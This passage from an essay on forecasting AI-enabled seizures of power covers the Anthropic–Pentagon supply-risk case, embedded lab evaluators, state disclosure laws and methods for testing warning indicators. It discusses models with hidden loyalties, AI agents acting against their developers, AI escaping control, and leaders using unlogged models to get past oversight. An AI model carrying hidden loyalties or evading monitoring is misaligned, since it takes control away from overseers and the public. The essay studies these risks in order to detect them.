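Michael argued in a memorandum that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The district court found that Anthropic had no technical means of doing so after delivering a model, and concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism.

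The appeals court looked at a different kind of control, which Anthropic has through training. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Department can't use the same model forever and that Anthropic shapes each new version. Under the applicable law, the company's good intentions made no difference. The majority also found that the Department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation.

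Both courts described real forms of control, since the developer controls what a model learns and the customer controls what it does after delivery. The Department can test each new model but has to infer how Anthropic trained it, and Anthropic can't see the Department's prompts. Neither side is well placed to notice misuse by the other, so an indicator needs data from both.

People also disagree about whose power the limits restrained. AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in court, describes them as "a private veto over lawful operations" and argues that accountable officials should set the terms of war. This is a serious objection, since the unelected leaders of AI developers are among the people who might seize power. But if machines replace soldiers who could refuse an order, a supplier's refusal may be one of the few checks left on a president. Because lowering one group's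 power here raises the other's, it is safer to record each side's vetoes separately than to combine them into one score.

The dispute may also make later ones harder to detect. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports Judge Karen Henderson's dissent, which argued that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic makes a similar argument in its request for a rehearing. If they are right, suppliers will give in before disputes become public, and the number of recorded disputes will fall as the pressure becomes more effective. The share of contracts that still contain limits would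 be a better indicator if researchers could obtain the contracts.

Suppliers now also have a reason not to question how the military uses their technology. Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk grew when Anthropic's leaders questioned the use of their technology during military operations. Bot Mutiny links this questioning to the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic told the Department before the ban that it did not object to that use, but the questioning still counted against it.

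The legal outcome remains open. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. The appeals court did not change the August ruling, which concerned a separate designation under another law.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators began to get much closer access to AI developers in late 2026. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce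 and Goodfire. Each has an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

Evaluators with an employee's access are potentially the best source of data on control inside a developer. They could see who approves changes, which accounts can reach a model without guardrails, and whether anyone reads the logs. Outsiders have no other regular way to check a company's own description of its safeguards. METR's October 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report shows why access to nonpublic information is useful. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

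So far, though, evaluators have mostly studied the AI rather than the people in charge of it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot that assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR also reviewed Anthropic's claims about the danger of AI automating research. The external tests that OpenAI describes for GPT-5 covered topics such as deception, hacking and laboratory planning. A model that carried out a chief executive's plot could pass all of these evaluations for loyalty to its developer.

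Forecasters could get some data on who controls powerful AI from the new arrangements with little extra work. METR's pilot report states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. Evaluators could publish a similar statement every quarter on whether their access had changed and whether anyone could use the best model without leaving a log. If the statements stopped, readers would be warned even if a confidentiality agreement kept the evaluators from explaining why.

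The weakness is that the companies invited the evaluators and could presumably send them away. A leader who meant to misuse a model would have good reason to narrow the evaluators' scope first, so a sudden narrowing is worth recording as an indicator, although a company might also narrow the scope for ordinary reasons such as cost or a leak.

### What the new state laws add

Three American states now require information from the largest developers, whether or not they want outsiders to have it.

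| Law | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protections | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar disclosures, plus annual independent audits | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

The details of the New York law come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the details of the Illinois audits come from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

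SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in a framework how it governs itself, how it manages risks from its internal use of models and how it protects unreleased models from unauthorised changes by insiders. A forecaster can use these frameworks as a baseline, comparing each year's with the last to see whether any approvals or reviews have disappeared. But the requirement on unauthorised changes doesn't cover a dangerous change made by an executive who has the authority to make it.

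SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out most seizures of power. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. In that incident, AI must help make a weapon of mass destruction, commit serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escape control. A bloodless coup would probably not qualify. The definition also excludes lawful federal government activity, so it wouldn't cover a president who built a loyal AI workforce by legal means.

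The definition also limits what whistleblowers can safely report. The law mainly protects employees whose job involves assessing or managing critical safety risks, when they report a breach of the law or a danger from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who noticed that the chief executive had a private, unlogged copy of a model might not be protected, and might not be sure that the discovery counted. Whistleblowers are still valuable because they are one of the few sources who could report intentions as well as permissions, although a plot that needs only five people has few potential whistleblowers.

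Audits in Illinois, the first of which are more than a year away, could test whether approvals and logs exist in practice. But if auditors only check that a developer follows its own framework, they will learn about executives' access only where the framework mentions it.

### When silence becomes a signal

Mandatory disclosure also makes silence informative. Suppose every developer could choose whether to publish a list of who can change its best model's instructions. If 30% of developers with sound checks published one, and 10% of those under one person's control did, silence would be 90/70, or about 1.3, times as likely from a developer under one person's control. A forecaster would learn almost nothing from it. If a law raised those shares to 95% and 40%, the ratio would be 60/5, or 12.

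These numbers are invented, and they ignore developers that publish a false list. A law discourages lying only if someone checks and the penalty is large enough to matter. New York's fine for a first violation would not deter an executive who is close to controlling a government. It is at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company the law covers.

People who know which indicators a forecaster watches will change the easiest ones first. Adding a compliant approver or moving a conversation to an aide's account takes almost no effort, while replacing 50,000 soldiers is much harder to hide. Indicators that are hard to fake therefore deserve more trust, but they also change slowly.

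### What none of these sources would reveal

| Control indicator | Why the new sources would miss it |
|---|---|
| How military and intelligence agencies use AI on secret networks | Developers can't see it, and the state laws apply to developers |
| How much of an automated force one person can command | It depends on the government's own rules, which may be secret |
| Limits on use that a supplier gave up under private pressure | Neither side has to publish the contract or the threat |
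| Whether approvers would really refuse an improper order | Records show who approved a change, and not what they would do in a crisis |
| Control of AI in China | The evaluators work at American companies, and American states can't compel the Chinese government to disclose anything |

Lawmakers and courts could fill some of these gaps. A legislative committee with security clearance could ask how many people an operation needs and who can command the military's AI, then publish only whether the answers had changed since the year before. The lawsuits over Anthropic made private emails and an internal memorandum public, but only because the company refused to give in and could afford to sue. Most of the evidence came out after the ban.

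Embedded evaluators could detect an executive's use of an unrestricted model if their agreements covered executives' accounts and they checked them, but neither company has announced such checks. Until one does, a forecaster can't treat the evaluators' silence as evidence that nobody has such access.

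## How an indicator can be tested before the event has happened

The test of the Task Force's global model included only 21 instability onsets, too few to estimate the model's hit rate precisely. There are no recorded events of AI-driven power concentration, so no hit rate can be calculated for an indicator of it.

A forecaster can measure an indicator's false alarm rate before the event has happened. If nobody has yet seized power with AI, every warning so far has been a false alarm. The false alarm rate limits how much a warning can raise the odds of a seizure. If the indicator gives a warning in 30% of country-years without a seizure, a warning can multiply the odds by at most 1/0.30, or about 3.3, even if the indicator would catch every seizure. At 5%, the limit is 20. A forecaster can therefore reject the indicators with the most false alarms now, though some of the rest may give few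 warnings only because they measure nothing relevant.

Waiting won't quickly provide enough data to test an indicator. Only a few developers and governments matter, and an indicator that stays high at one company for two years is closer to one observation than to eight quarterly ones. AI models also change so fast that a result from 2026 may not hold in 2028, and coup-forecasting models lost accuracy even without such a change. People who know what a forecaster is watching may hide it, so an indicator that worked while it was private could fail once the forecaster publishes it.

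### Outcomes that stand in for a seizure

A surrogate outcome is a more frequent event that stands in for the rare one. Doctors use surrogates because the outcomes that matter most to patients can take years to appear. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint*, for example, tested whether relapses in the first year of multiple sclerosis treatment could stand in for lasting disability at two years.

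For AI, the surrogate might be a government's exclusive claim on a model, or the removal of a body that oversees officials. A forecaster would check whether her indicator tends to rise before such events. But the indicator might predict the surrogate well and still be unrelated to seizures of power.

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice worked out when doctors could trust a surrogate. *Informed decision‐making* quotes his standard, that a surrogate should "yield unambiguous information about differential treatment effects on the true ...". Researchers usually check four conditions. In the table, the treatment is exclusive access to a powerful model, and the surrogate is the removal of an oversight body.

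| Condition in medicine | Counterpart for AI | Can anyone check it now? |
|---|---|---|
| The treatment affects the true outcome | Exclusive access changes the risk of a seizure | No |
| The treatment affects the surrogate | Exclusive access changes how often governments remove oversight bodies | Yes, but slowly |
| The surrogate and the true outcome are correlated | Seizures are more common after such removals | Only for seizures without AI |
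| The treatment has no further effect once the surrogate is known | Exclusive access adds to the risk only by way of such removals | No |

The last condition is the demanding one. If *T* is a seizure, *S* a removal and *Z* exclusive access, it requires that

P(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*T* | *S*).

A surrogate can miss much of an indicator's effect, as some invented numbers show. Suppose governments remove an oversight body in 10% of country-years without exclusive access and 20% of those with it. A seizure occurs in 2% of country-years with a removal and 0.1% of the rest. If those seizure rates hold regardless of access, exclusive access raises the annual risk from 0.29% to 0.48%, and the surrogate, removal of the oversight body, captures the whole effect. But a leader with exclusive access may be able to seize power without removing the oversight body. If such leaders do so in 1% of the years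 in which the body survives, their annual risk is 1.2%. That is about four times the risk without exclusive access, while a forecaster who relied on the surrogate would have expected less than twice the risk.

Medical researchers struggle with this condition even though they can observe both outcomes in the same patients. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it a very high and probably unrealistic standard. According to *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints*, a single trial usually has too little statistical power to verify it, which is one reason researchers pool patients from several trials. Forecasters could do the equivalent for seizures of power by checking the link between removals and self-coups separately in several regions and decades. A link that held in all of them would be more likely to hold if the way people seize power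 changed again.

No surrogate for AI-driven power concentration can meet Prentice's standard today, because two of the four conditions involve an event that hasn't happened. The criteria are still useful for choosing between surrogates. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for medical trials, describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice. It also describes a later approach that requires "causal necessity", meaning that a treatment can affect the true outcome only if it has also affected the surrogate. For AI, people can at least argue about whether a group could seize power without the surrogate ever occurring.

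The choice of surrogate depends on how the group would seize power. The table pairs each of the three dangers that Forethought describes with a possible surrogate, though these pairings are judgements.

| Danger | Possible surrogate | How a group could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| An AI workforce loyal to one leader | Removal of a body that oversees officials or soldiers | Leave the body in place but starve it of staff |
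| Hidden loyalties | Discovery of a secret instruction in a model already in use | Hide the loyalty well enough that nobody finds it |
| Exclusive access | A government's formal claim to sole use of a model | Use an unreleased model privately |

Hidden loyalties have the worst surrogate, because it records only the loyalties that failed to stay hidden. But if a forecaster tested every indicator against the removal of oversight bodies instead, the resulting set would detect open abuses of power and miss secret ones.

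### Backtests on older seizures of power

A backtest applies an indicator to past cases whose outcomes are known. Past leaders had no advanced AI, so the forecaster first has to find a historical equivalent for the indicator. For example, sole control of a secret police force or the state broadcaster might stand in for sole access to a powerful model.

There are enough past cases to test an indicator on. *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith 2024) combines eight datasets with the author's own research to list 147 self-coups from 1950 to 2022, plus 90 incidents that came close but did not fully meet its criteria. *Incumbent takeovers* (Baturo and Tolstrup 2023) uses a broader definition, which covers leaders who expand their power in democracies and autocracies alike, and counts 495 events between 1918 and 2019. Only 279 leaders were responsible for those events, so many are successive steps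 by the same person. A forecaster who treated them as independent would be too confident in her result, so keeping one event per leader would be safer.

Three precautions matter more than the choice of list. The researcher needs to include country-years without a self-coup, as in the Task Force's case-control design, because leaders who never attempted one may also have controlled the secret police. She should exclude anything the leader took over in the last few weeks, since soldiers occupying a television station are already part of the seizure. The coders should work from files that stop before the outcome, or they will tend to find ominous signs in cases they know ended badly.

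Even a careful backtest depends on an analogy. *Using Quantitative and Qualitative Models to Forecast Instability* (Goldstone 2008) warns that analogies between countries, such as Iran in 2008 and Russia in 1916, can be coincidental or superficial. Their accuracy is also hard to measure, because analysts rarely make predictions for dozens of countries at once. Turning an analogy into a coding rule and applying it to hundreds of country-years makes its accuracy measurable, but the likeness may still be superficial. Secret police forces, for example, are an imperfect analogy for AI because they have thousands of officers who might refuse an order, and AI matters here largely because it might not refuse.

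If the translated indicator passes, that shows leaders who escaped supervision of one powerful tool often went on to attack other checks on their power. It can't show how much AI would add to the risk. A failure would count against the indicator, but its supporters could reply that past cases don't apply to AI, which is a good reason to agree beforehand on how much a failure should matter.

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) covers more recent cases that involve AI itself, comparing AI systems that enable authoritarian practices under different kinds of government. The systems share features such as gaps in oversight, heavy reliance on automation and the merging of administrative with military infrastructure. These features aren't closely tied to regime type, and they don't require very advanced AI. Coders could turn them into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the army can search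 a database that a civilian agency built to pay benefits. But the comparison includes only systems that enable authoritarianism, so it can't show how many harmless systems have the same features.

### Near misses

Failed and abandoned coup attempts provide more cases for testing an indicator. The Cline Center codes each coup event as realised, unrealised or a conspiracy, and the last two categories add about three cases for every two realised coups.

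For AI, a near miss could be any stopped or reversed attempt to get powerful AI without the usual checks. Coding the act is safer than coding the motive. For example, in the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, coders could agree that a government demanded a model without its supplier's limits and that the supplier refused. They would probably never agree on whether anyone in the government wanted to escape democratic control. A simple scale would record whether those making the attempt were refused access, gained it and lost it within a year, or gained it and kept it. Coders should also record who stopped the attempt and how good the evidence is.

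The choice of near misses can change the result of a test. Tetlock and colleagues rescored their experts' long-range forecasts as if certain events that didn't happen had happened. The specialists' advantage over generalists grew when they counted Iran as having acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, but disappeared when they counted a nuclear war as having happened. A forecaster should therefore choose which near misses count before seeing the results, and report how her indicator performs with and without them.

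Near misses are also a biased sample. Careless plotters leave more traces and fail more often, so an indicator will probably detect failed attempts better than it would detect a successful one. Coders need to keep watching a country after they record a near miss, because dictators who survive a coup attempt often use the opportunity to gather power quickly.

All these tests need coding rules that different people apply in the same way. Tetlock and colleagues use the "clairvoyance test", which requires that a clairvoyant could answer the question without asking what it means. "Does the president have exclusive access to the best AI?" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask whether a senator's one-hour demonstration counts as access. Once the wording passes, two coders can code the same files separately, and Cohen's kappa measures how much they agree beyond chance. High agreement shows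 that the rule is clear, but a clearly defined indicator may still have no predictive value.

### Scenario exercises

Invented cases can include things that history lacks, such as an automated army, but people may invent what they already fear. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12 of the US Federal Emergency Management Agency's 15 national planning scenarios concerned terrorism. The paper's own method fixes three yes-or-no dimensions in advance, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and finds a scenario for each of the eight combinations. It does this for four kinds of threat, including power concentration.

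Mengesha and colleagues designed the method to find out what governments need to be able to do in a crisis, but a forecaster could use it to test an indicator. Her three dimensions might be whether a government or a company leads the seizure, whether it is sudden or gradual, and whether it is open or secret. One team would write a story for each of the eight combinations, plus eight more in which AI advances just as fast and nobody seizes power. For each story, the team would produce the documents that an outsider could see in each quarter. Coders who don't know the endings would then apply the indicator's rule to the documents. When several stories fit the same combination, Mengesha and colleagues prefer the more severe one. That makes sense for planning, but in this test it would overstate the indicator's accuracy, since drastic seizures are probably easier to notice.

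The exercise is good at finding blind spots. For example, it could show that an indicator warns of every seizure by a government and none by a company, which no backtest on self-coups could have revealed. But the exercise can't show how likely any of the stories is. The writers and the indicator's designers have also probably read the same few papers on AI-enabled coups, so the stories will tend to contain the signs that the theory predicts.

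The work is also slow. In their pilot, Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of 65 government capabilities, each at most twice. They treat the results as provisional, including the finding that existing institutions are less ready for power concentration than for biological or cyber threats. They also tried using language models as raters, which could make it practical to code hundreds of stories. But two copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, so their agreement would be poor evidence that a rule is clear.

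### Asking experts how an indicator would change their minds

A conditional forecast is an estimate of how likely one event is if another happens. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used such forecasts in *Conditional Trees* to look for early signs that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, asking each for a probability of extinction and then for earlier events that would change it. Question writers turned the answers into 75 questions with exact thresholds. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their forecast of extinction.

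The researchers ranked the questions by value of information, which is how far the answer would be expected to move a forecaster's belief. If *U* is the outcome that matters and *C* the earlier event, one simple version is

P(*C*) × |P(*U* | *C*) − P(*U*)| + P(not *C*) × |P(*U* | not *C*) − P(*U*)|.

Suppose an expert gives a seizure of power a 4% chance. She thinks an indicator has a 20% chance of rising, and she would raise her estimate to 8% if it did. To be consistent, she must lower her estimate to 3% if it doesn't, because 0.2 × 8% + 0.8 × 3% = 4%. The expected change in her estimate is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1, or 1.6 percentage points. A more dramatic indicator that would raise her estimate to 40%, but has only a 0.5% chance of appearing, has an expected change of about 0.4 points. An expert who says 8% if the first indicator rises and 4% if it doesn't is being inconsistent if she also puts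 the overall chance at 4%, since the average of the two must be higher than 4%.

One of the most informative questions in the study is closely related to power concentration. The question is whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will do at least one of several things, such as keeping 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election or restricting the movement of more than 3% of residents for three months. McCaslin and colleagues found that learning the answer would be expected to resolve about 3.6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction. Only a question about large-scale deaths scored higher in their comparison with popular questions from forecasting platforms. The thresholds are a good model for a coding rule, although they don't distinguish between AI that acts by itself and AI that follows a president's orders. The score doesn't carry over to seizures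 of power, because a question can be much less informative about them than about extinction. The score also comes from only eight people.

Even the best indicators may do little to resolve disagreement. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together people worried about AI and sceptics. The typical pair were 22.7 percentage points apart on the chance of an existential catastrophe. One of the best questions that would be answered by 2030 was expected to narrow that gap by only 1.2 points.

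Conditional forecasts about distant outcomes also take too long to check. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) invites the public to forecast four pairs of questions from the study, but the main question runs until 2100. *Improving judgments of existential risk* recommends reciprocal scoring, in which skilled forecasters try to predict one another's judgements. This gives them a reason to think carefully now, but a group that shares a mistake would still score well. A better way to test an indicator is to ask about a nearer outcome as a surrogate, such as how likely the government is to remove an oversight body within two years if the indicator rises. Forecasters would have some answers by the end of the decade.

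### What the expert studies of 2026 provide

The largest recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), is a Delphi survey in which 272 AI experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. On average, they put the chance of catastrophic harm from "power centralization" by 2030 at 18% if governments and companies carry on as now, and at 11% if they take pragmatic precautions. Almost a quarter (23.5%) listed it among their three greatest concerns, and only weapons and cyberattacks drew a larger share.

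The 18% covers more than the chance that a small group will seize power. The survey's definition includes any AI-driven concentration of power and resources that leads to unfair benefits and greater inequality. The harm could be irreversible authoritarian rule, but a financial loss of more than $100 billion would also count. The 95% interval, from 12% to 25%, describes uncertainty about the panel's average, and individual experts may have differed much more. Saeri and colleagues present the figures as beliefs rather than calibrated frequencies.

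*Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer nonplus, gives a newer estimate with a narrower definition. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. This is one person's figure, which the post describes as a mixture of gut estimates and a simple model built on more gut estimates. It doesn't corroborate the survey's similar figure of 18%, because the two describe different events over different periods.

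The breakdown by route is more useful than the total. In nonplus's estimate, most of the risk involves a head of government, and routes involving only AI company leaders add up to about 8%. If that is roughly right, it makes sense to backtest indicators on self-coups, but doing so leaves out a sizeable minority of the risk.

Neither estimate tests an indicator, because neither shows how the probability would change if the indicator changed. A panel using the Delphi method could easily estimate this. Its members could read the indicator's history, estimate the probability of a surrogate event with the indicator high and with it low, and revise their estimates after seeing one another's reasons.

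The results of other AI forecasts give some evidence of how far to trust such a panel. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Less than two years later, an Anthropic mathematician used Claude to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis.

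Forecasts over shorter periods were much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40% and the result was 40.7%. But the median was 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking. That error matters here because hacking is one of the skills a small group might use against a government.

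These results concern what AI can do, but a seizure of power also depends on how people and institutions behave. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or GDP so far. So experts may underestimate how fast AI capabilities advance without being equally wrong about politics, though nobody has scored their forecasts of anything like a seizure of power. Conditional questions avoid part of the problem, because an expert who is wrong by five years about when a government will have a decisive model can still give a sensible answer about what that government would do next.

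### One indicator from start to finish

The indicator in this example is exclusive executive access: the head of government can use AI that nobody else in the state can use or inspect. The numbers are invented, but the steps are ones that a small team could carry out. The team starts by publishing its coding rule. A country counts as "yes" in a given quarter if all of these are true:

- An office that answers to the head of government uses an AI model more capable than any available to the public.
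- No legislative committee, court or audit office outside the executive can use the same version or read the records of its use.
- Both conditions have held for at least 90 days.

When the documents don't settle the matter, coders write "unknown" and must not treat it as "no". The reported use of Anthropic's Mythos by some American agencies from April 2026 would be "unknown" unless someone could establish who outside the executive was able to see the records. The indicator requires a more capable model because otherwise every tax office with its own fraud detector would trigger a warning. This requirement can make the indicator miss some cases, since *From Democracies to Autocracies* found that fairly ordinary systems can also serve authoritarian ends.

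For the backtest, the rule becomes "the leader's office had sole control of a police, intelligence or broadcasting service, and no outside body could inspect it". The surrogate for future years is that a court, legislative committee or audit office that oversees the executive is abolished or disabled. The team publishes its pass marks before anyone opens a file.

| Test | Pass mark | Invented result |
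|---|---|---|
| Two coders, 80 historical files | Kappa of at least 0.7 | 0.69, then 0.78 with a clearer rule and new files |
| Backtest, 60 self-coups and 180 quiet country-years | A warning multiplies the odds by at least 1.5, at the low end of the 95% interval | 3.0 (1.9 to 4.7) |
| Eight seizure scenarios and eight harmless ones | Six seizures caught six months ahead, no more than two false alarms | Five caught, one false alarm |
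| Conditional forecasts from 20 experts | The median expert would raise the odds of the surrogate by at least half | Raised by 60% |
| Surrogate in 20 later country-years coded "yes" | At least four removals within two years | Not yet known |

The pass marks are arbitrary, as most thresholds are. Fixing them early stops the team from choosing whichever ones its indicator happens to meet.

In the first round, the coders agreed on 72 of the 80 files. Each answered "yes" for 16, so chance would have produced 68% agreement, and kappa was (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.69. Most of the disagreements concerned state broadcasters whose supervisory boards existed only on paper. The team changed the rule so that a board counts only if it has published a decision in the past year, then tested the new rule on files that neither coder had seen.

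In the backtest, 27 of the 60 self-coups had a warning (45%), as did 27 of the 180 quiet country-years (15%), so a warning multiplies the odds by 3. The standard error of the logarithm of that ratio is

√(1/27 − 1/60 + 1/27 − 1/180) ≈ 0.23,

which gives an interval from 1.9 to 4.7. With a third as many cases in the same proportions, the interval would have run from 1.4 to 6.5 and the indicator would have failed. Even the passing result is modest. If seizures occur in 0.1% of country-years, a warning raises the probability to 0.3%.

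In the scenarios, the indicator caught all four seizures led by a government but only one of the four led by a company. The team could narrow its claim to seizures by heads of government, but it would have to test that claim on new scenarios, because it would have chosen the claim to fit the results from the old ones. On nonplus's figures, the narrower indicator would miss about a third of the risk.

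The surrogate test will take the longest and may well give the wrong answer. Suppose an indicator is good because governments remove an oversight body in 15% of two-year periods with exclusive access and only 5% of those without it. If the 20 cases are independent, a useless indicator would reach the mark of four removals less than 2% of the time, but the good one would reach it only 35% of the time. With 60 cases and a mark of seven, a useless indicator would pass about 3% of the time and the good one about 82%. Even if ten countries a year met the rule, the team would need six years to collect 60 cases and two more to see the last outcomes.

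## How to score the warnings and decide when to raise the alarm

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and its outcome into a number. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the best-known one in 1950. If *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the Brier score is the average of

(*p* − *o*)²

over all the forecasts. The logarithmic score is the average of −log *p* for the events and −log(1 − *p*) for the non-events. Lower scores are better, and under both rules a forecaster does best on average by stating the probability she really believes.

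When events are rare, almost anyone who gives low probabilities gets an excellent Brier score. The ten-year test of coup forecasts from Predictive Heuristics contained 18 coup attempts, a rate of 1.2%, which implies about 1,500 country-years. Someone who said 0% every time would have missed all 18 attempts and still received a nearly perfect score of 0.012, compared with 0.25 for someone who always said 50%.

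The remedy is to measure skill relative to the base rate:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's score / score from always stating the base rate).

The last forecaster in this table is hypothetical. She gives each of 100 risky country-years a 10% chance of an attempt and each of the rest a 0.57% chance. Ten of the 18 attempts fall in her risky group.

| Forecast | Brier score | Brier skill | Log score | Log skill |
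|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0% | 0.0120 | −1% | Infinite | None |
| Always 0.1% | 0.0120 | −1% | 0.084 | −29% |
| Always 1.2% | 0.0119 | 0% | 0.065 | 0% |
| 10% or 0.57% | 0.0113 | 5% | 0.055 | 16% |

Her raw Brier score is only 0.0007 better than that of the person who always says 0%, although her forecasts are far more useful. The log score separates them more clearly because it penalises confident mistakes heavily. If an event happens even once after a forecast of 0%, the score becomes infinite.

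A forecaster's calibration also needs checking. If she gave each of 100 country-years a 10% chance of a coup attempt, about ten should have had one, though the number would usually fall between 4 and 16 by chance alone. Good calibration isn't enough, because someone who always forecast the base rate of 1.2% would be perfectly calibrated but would never tell anyone which country to watch.

Nobody knows the base rate of AI-driven power concentration, so forecasters have to agree on a comparison forecast in advance. It would be sensible to measure skill against two or three, such as 0.1% and 1% a year, and see whether the ranking of forecasters changes.

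### Signals and noise

Economists who try to predict financial crises usually want a yes-or-no warning rather than a probability. *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, 1998) proposed the signals approach, in which an indicator gives a signal whenever it crosses a threshold. A signal is good if a currency crisis follows within 24 months, and noise otherwise.

Berg and Pattillo (1999), in *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, explain the calculation. Every month falls into one of four cells:

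| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | A | B |
| No signal | C | D |

The noise-to-signal ratio is

(B / (B + D)) / (A / (A + C)),

which is the false alarm rate divided by the hit rate. It is therefore the inverse of the number by which a warning multiplies the odds. A ratio of 0.25 means that a signal makes the odds of a crisis four times as high, and an indicator with a ratio of 1 or more is useless.

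Kaminsky and colleagues chose the threshold for each indicator that minimized this ratio. Each threshold was a percentile of the country's own history, so a signal might mean "credit growth in this country's highest 20% of months". When Berg and Pattillo repeated the exercise for 23 countries from 1970 to April 1995, eight of the 15 original indicators were informative. The best was an exchange rate far from its trend, with a ratio of 0.25. The ratio was 0.60 for export growth and 1.59 for stock prices, which means that stock price signals were more common in quiet times than before crises.

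Minimising the ratio can favour indicators that rarely signal. An indicator that gave one correct signal in 30 years, and no others, would have a perfect ratio of 0 even if it missed nine other crises. *Early warning indicators of banking crises* (Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann, 2018), from the Bank for International Settlements, avoids this by considering only thresholds that catch at least two-thirds of crises.

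The choice of threshold can still depend on very few events. In Britain, the ratio of credit to GDP rose at least 9 percentage points above its long-run trend before the banking crises of 1991 and 2007. A threshold above 11.5 points would have missed the 2007 crisis and cut the British hit rate from 100% to 50%.

### The record in later crises

The Asian crisis of 1997 was the first serious test of the signals approach. Berg and Pattillo combined the indicators, giving more weight to the less noisy ones, and asked what a forecaster would have concluded from the thresholds available before the crisis. They counted an alarm whenever the estimated probability of a crisis exceeded 25%.

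The system raised 83 alarms, of which 52 were false. It gave an alarm in only 31 of the 122 monthly observations that came before a crisis. The noise-to-signal ratio was 0.61, so an alarm multiplied the odds of a crisis by about 1.7. That is no better than export growth alone had been on the older data. Throughout 1996 the system put the probability of a crisis below 17% for Thailand and Indonesia and above 30% for Brazil and the Philippines, although Thailand and Indonesia were the ones about to have crises. Brazil's currency did collapse in January 1999, just too late for the 24-month window.

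The forecasts were still better than guessing. Berg and Pattillo also tested two rival models, one built on annual data and one on Mexico's 1994 crisis, and neither gave useful forecasts.

Other economists judged the approach more favorably. Edison's *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* found that it anticipated some of the crises of 1997 and 1998 fairly well, despite several weaknesses. Kaminsky (2000) examined 102 financial crises in 20 countries and argued that the Asian ones were not a new type, since they too struck economies already in distress. Even if that is true, the warnings can still be imprecise, because distressed economies often escape a crisis.

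*Assessing Early Warning Systems* (Berg, Borensztein and Pattillo, 2004) reports mixed results for several models whose live forecasts International Monetary Fund staff had followed since 1999. One long-horizon model beat guesswork, credit ratings and private analysts' risk scores, but two short-horizon private-sector models generally did poorly.

Economists disagree about whether the usual indicators predicted which countries the 2008 crisis would hit. Rose and Spiegel (2009), in *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis*, tested more than 60 possible causes and found no link between most of the popular ones and which countries suffered. Frankel and Saravelos (2012), in *Can Leading Indicators Assess Country Vulnerability?*, found that low foreign reserves in 2007 did predict which countries were hit. They think their results were stronger because they dated the shock from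 late 2008 to early 2009, while earlier studies used annual data. A forecaster who chooses the event's dates afterwards could therefore make the same indicator look good or bad.

### Credit only for warnings in time to act

The 24-month rule gives full credit to a signal that comes a week before a crisis. Aldasoro and colleagues use a three-year window and note that one could leave out the final year, which is too late for major preventive steps. Drehmann and Juselius (2012), in *Improving EWIs for banking crises*, want signals at least a year ahead, because banks get a year to comply with higher capital requirements. They also set an outer limit of five years, because a warning during a popular boom loses political support if nothing happens.

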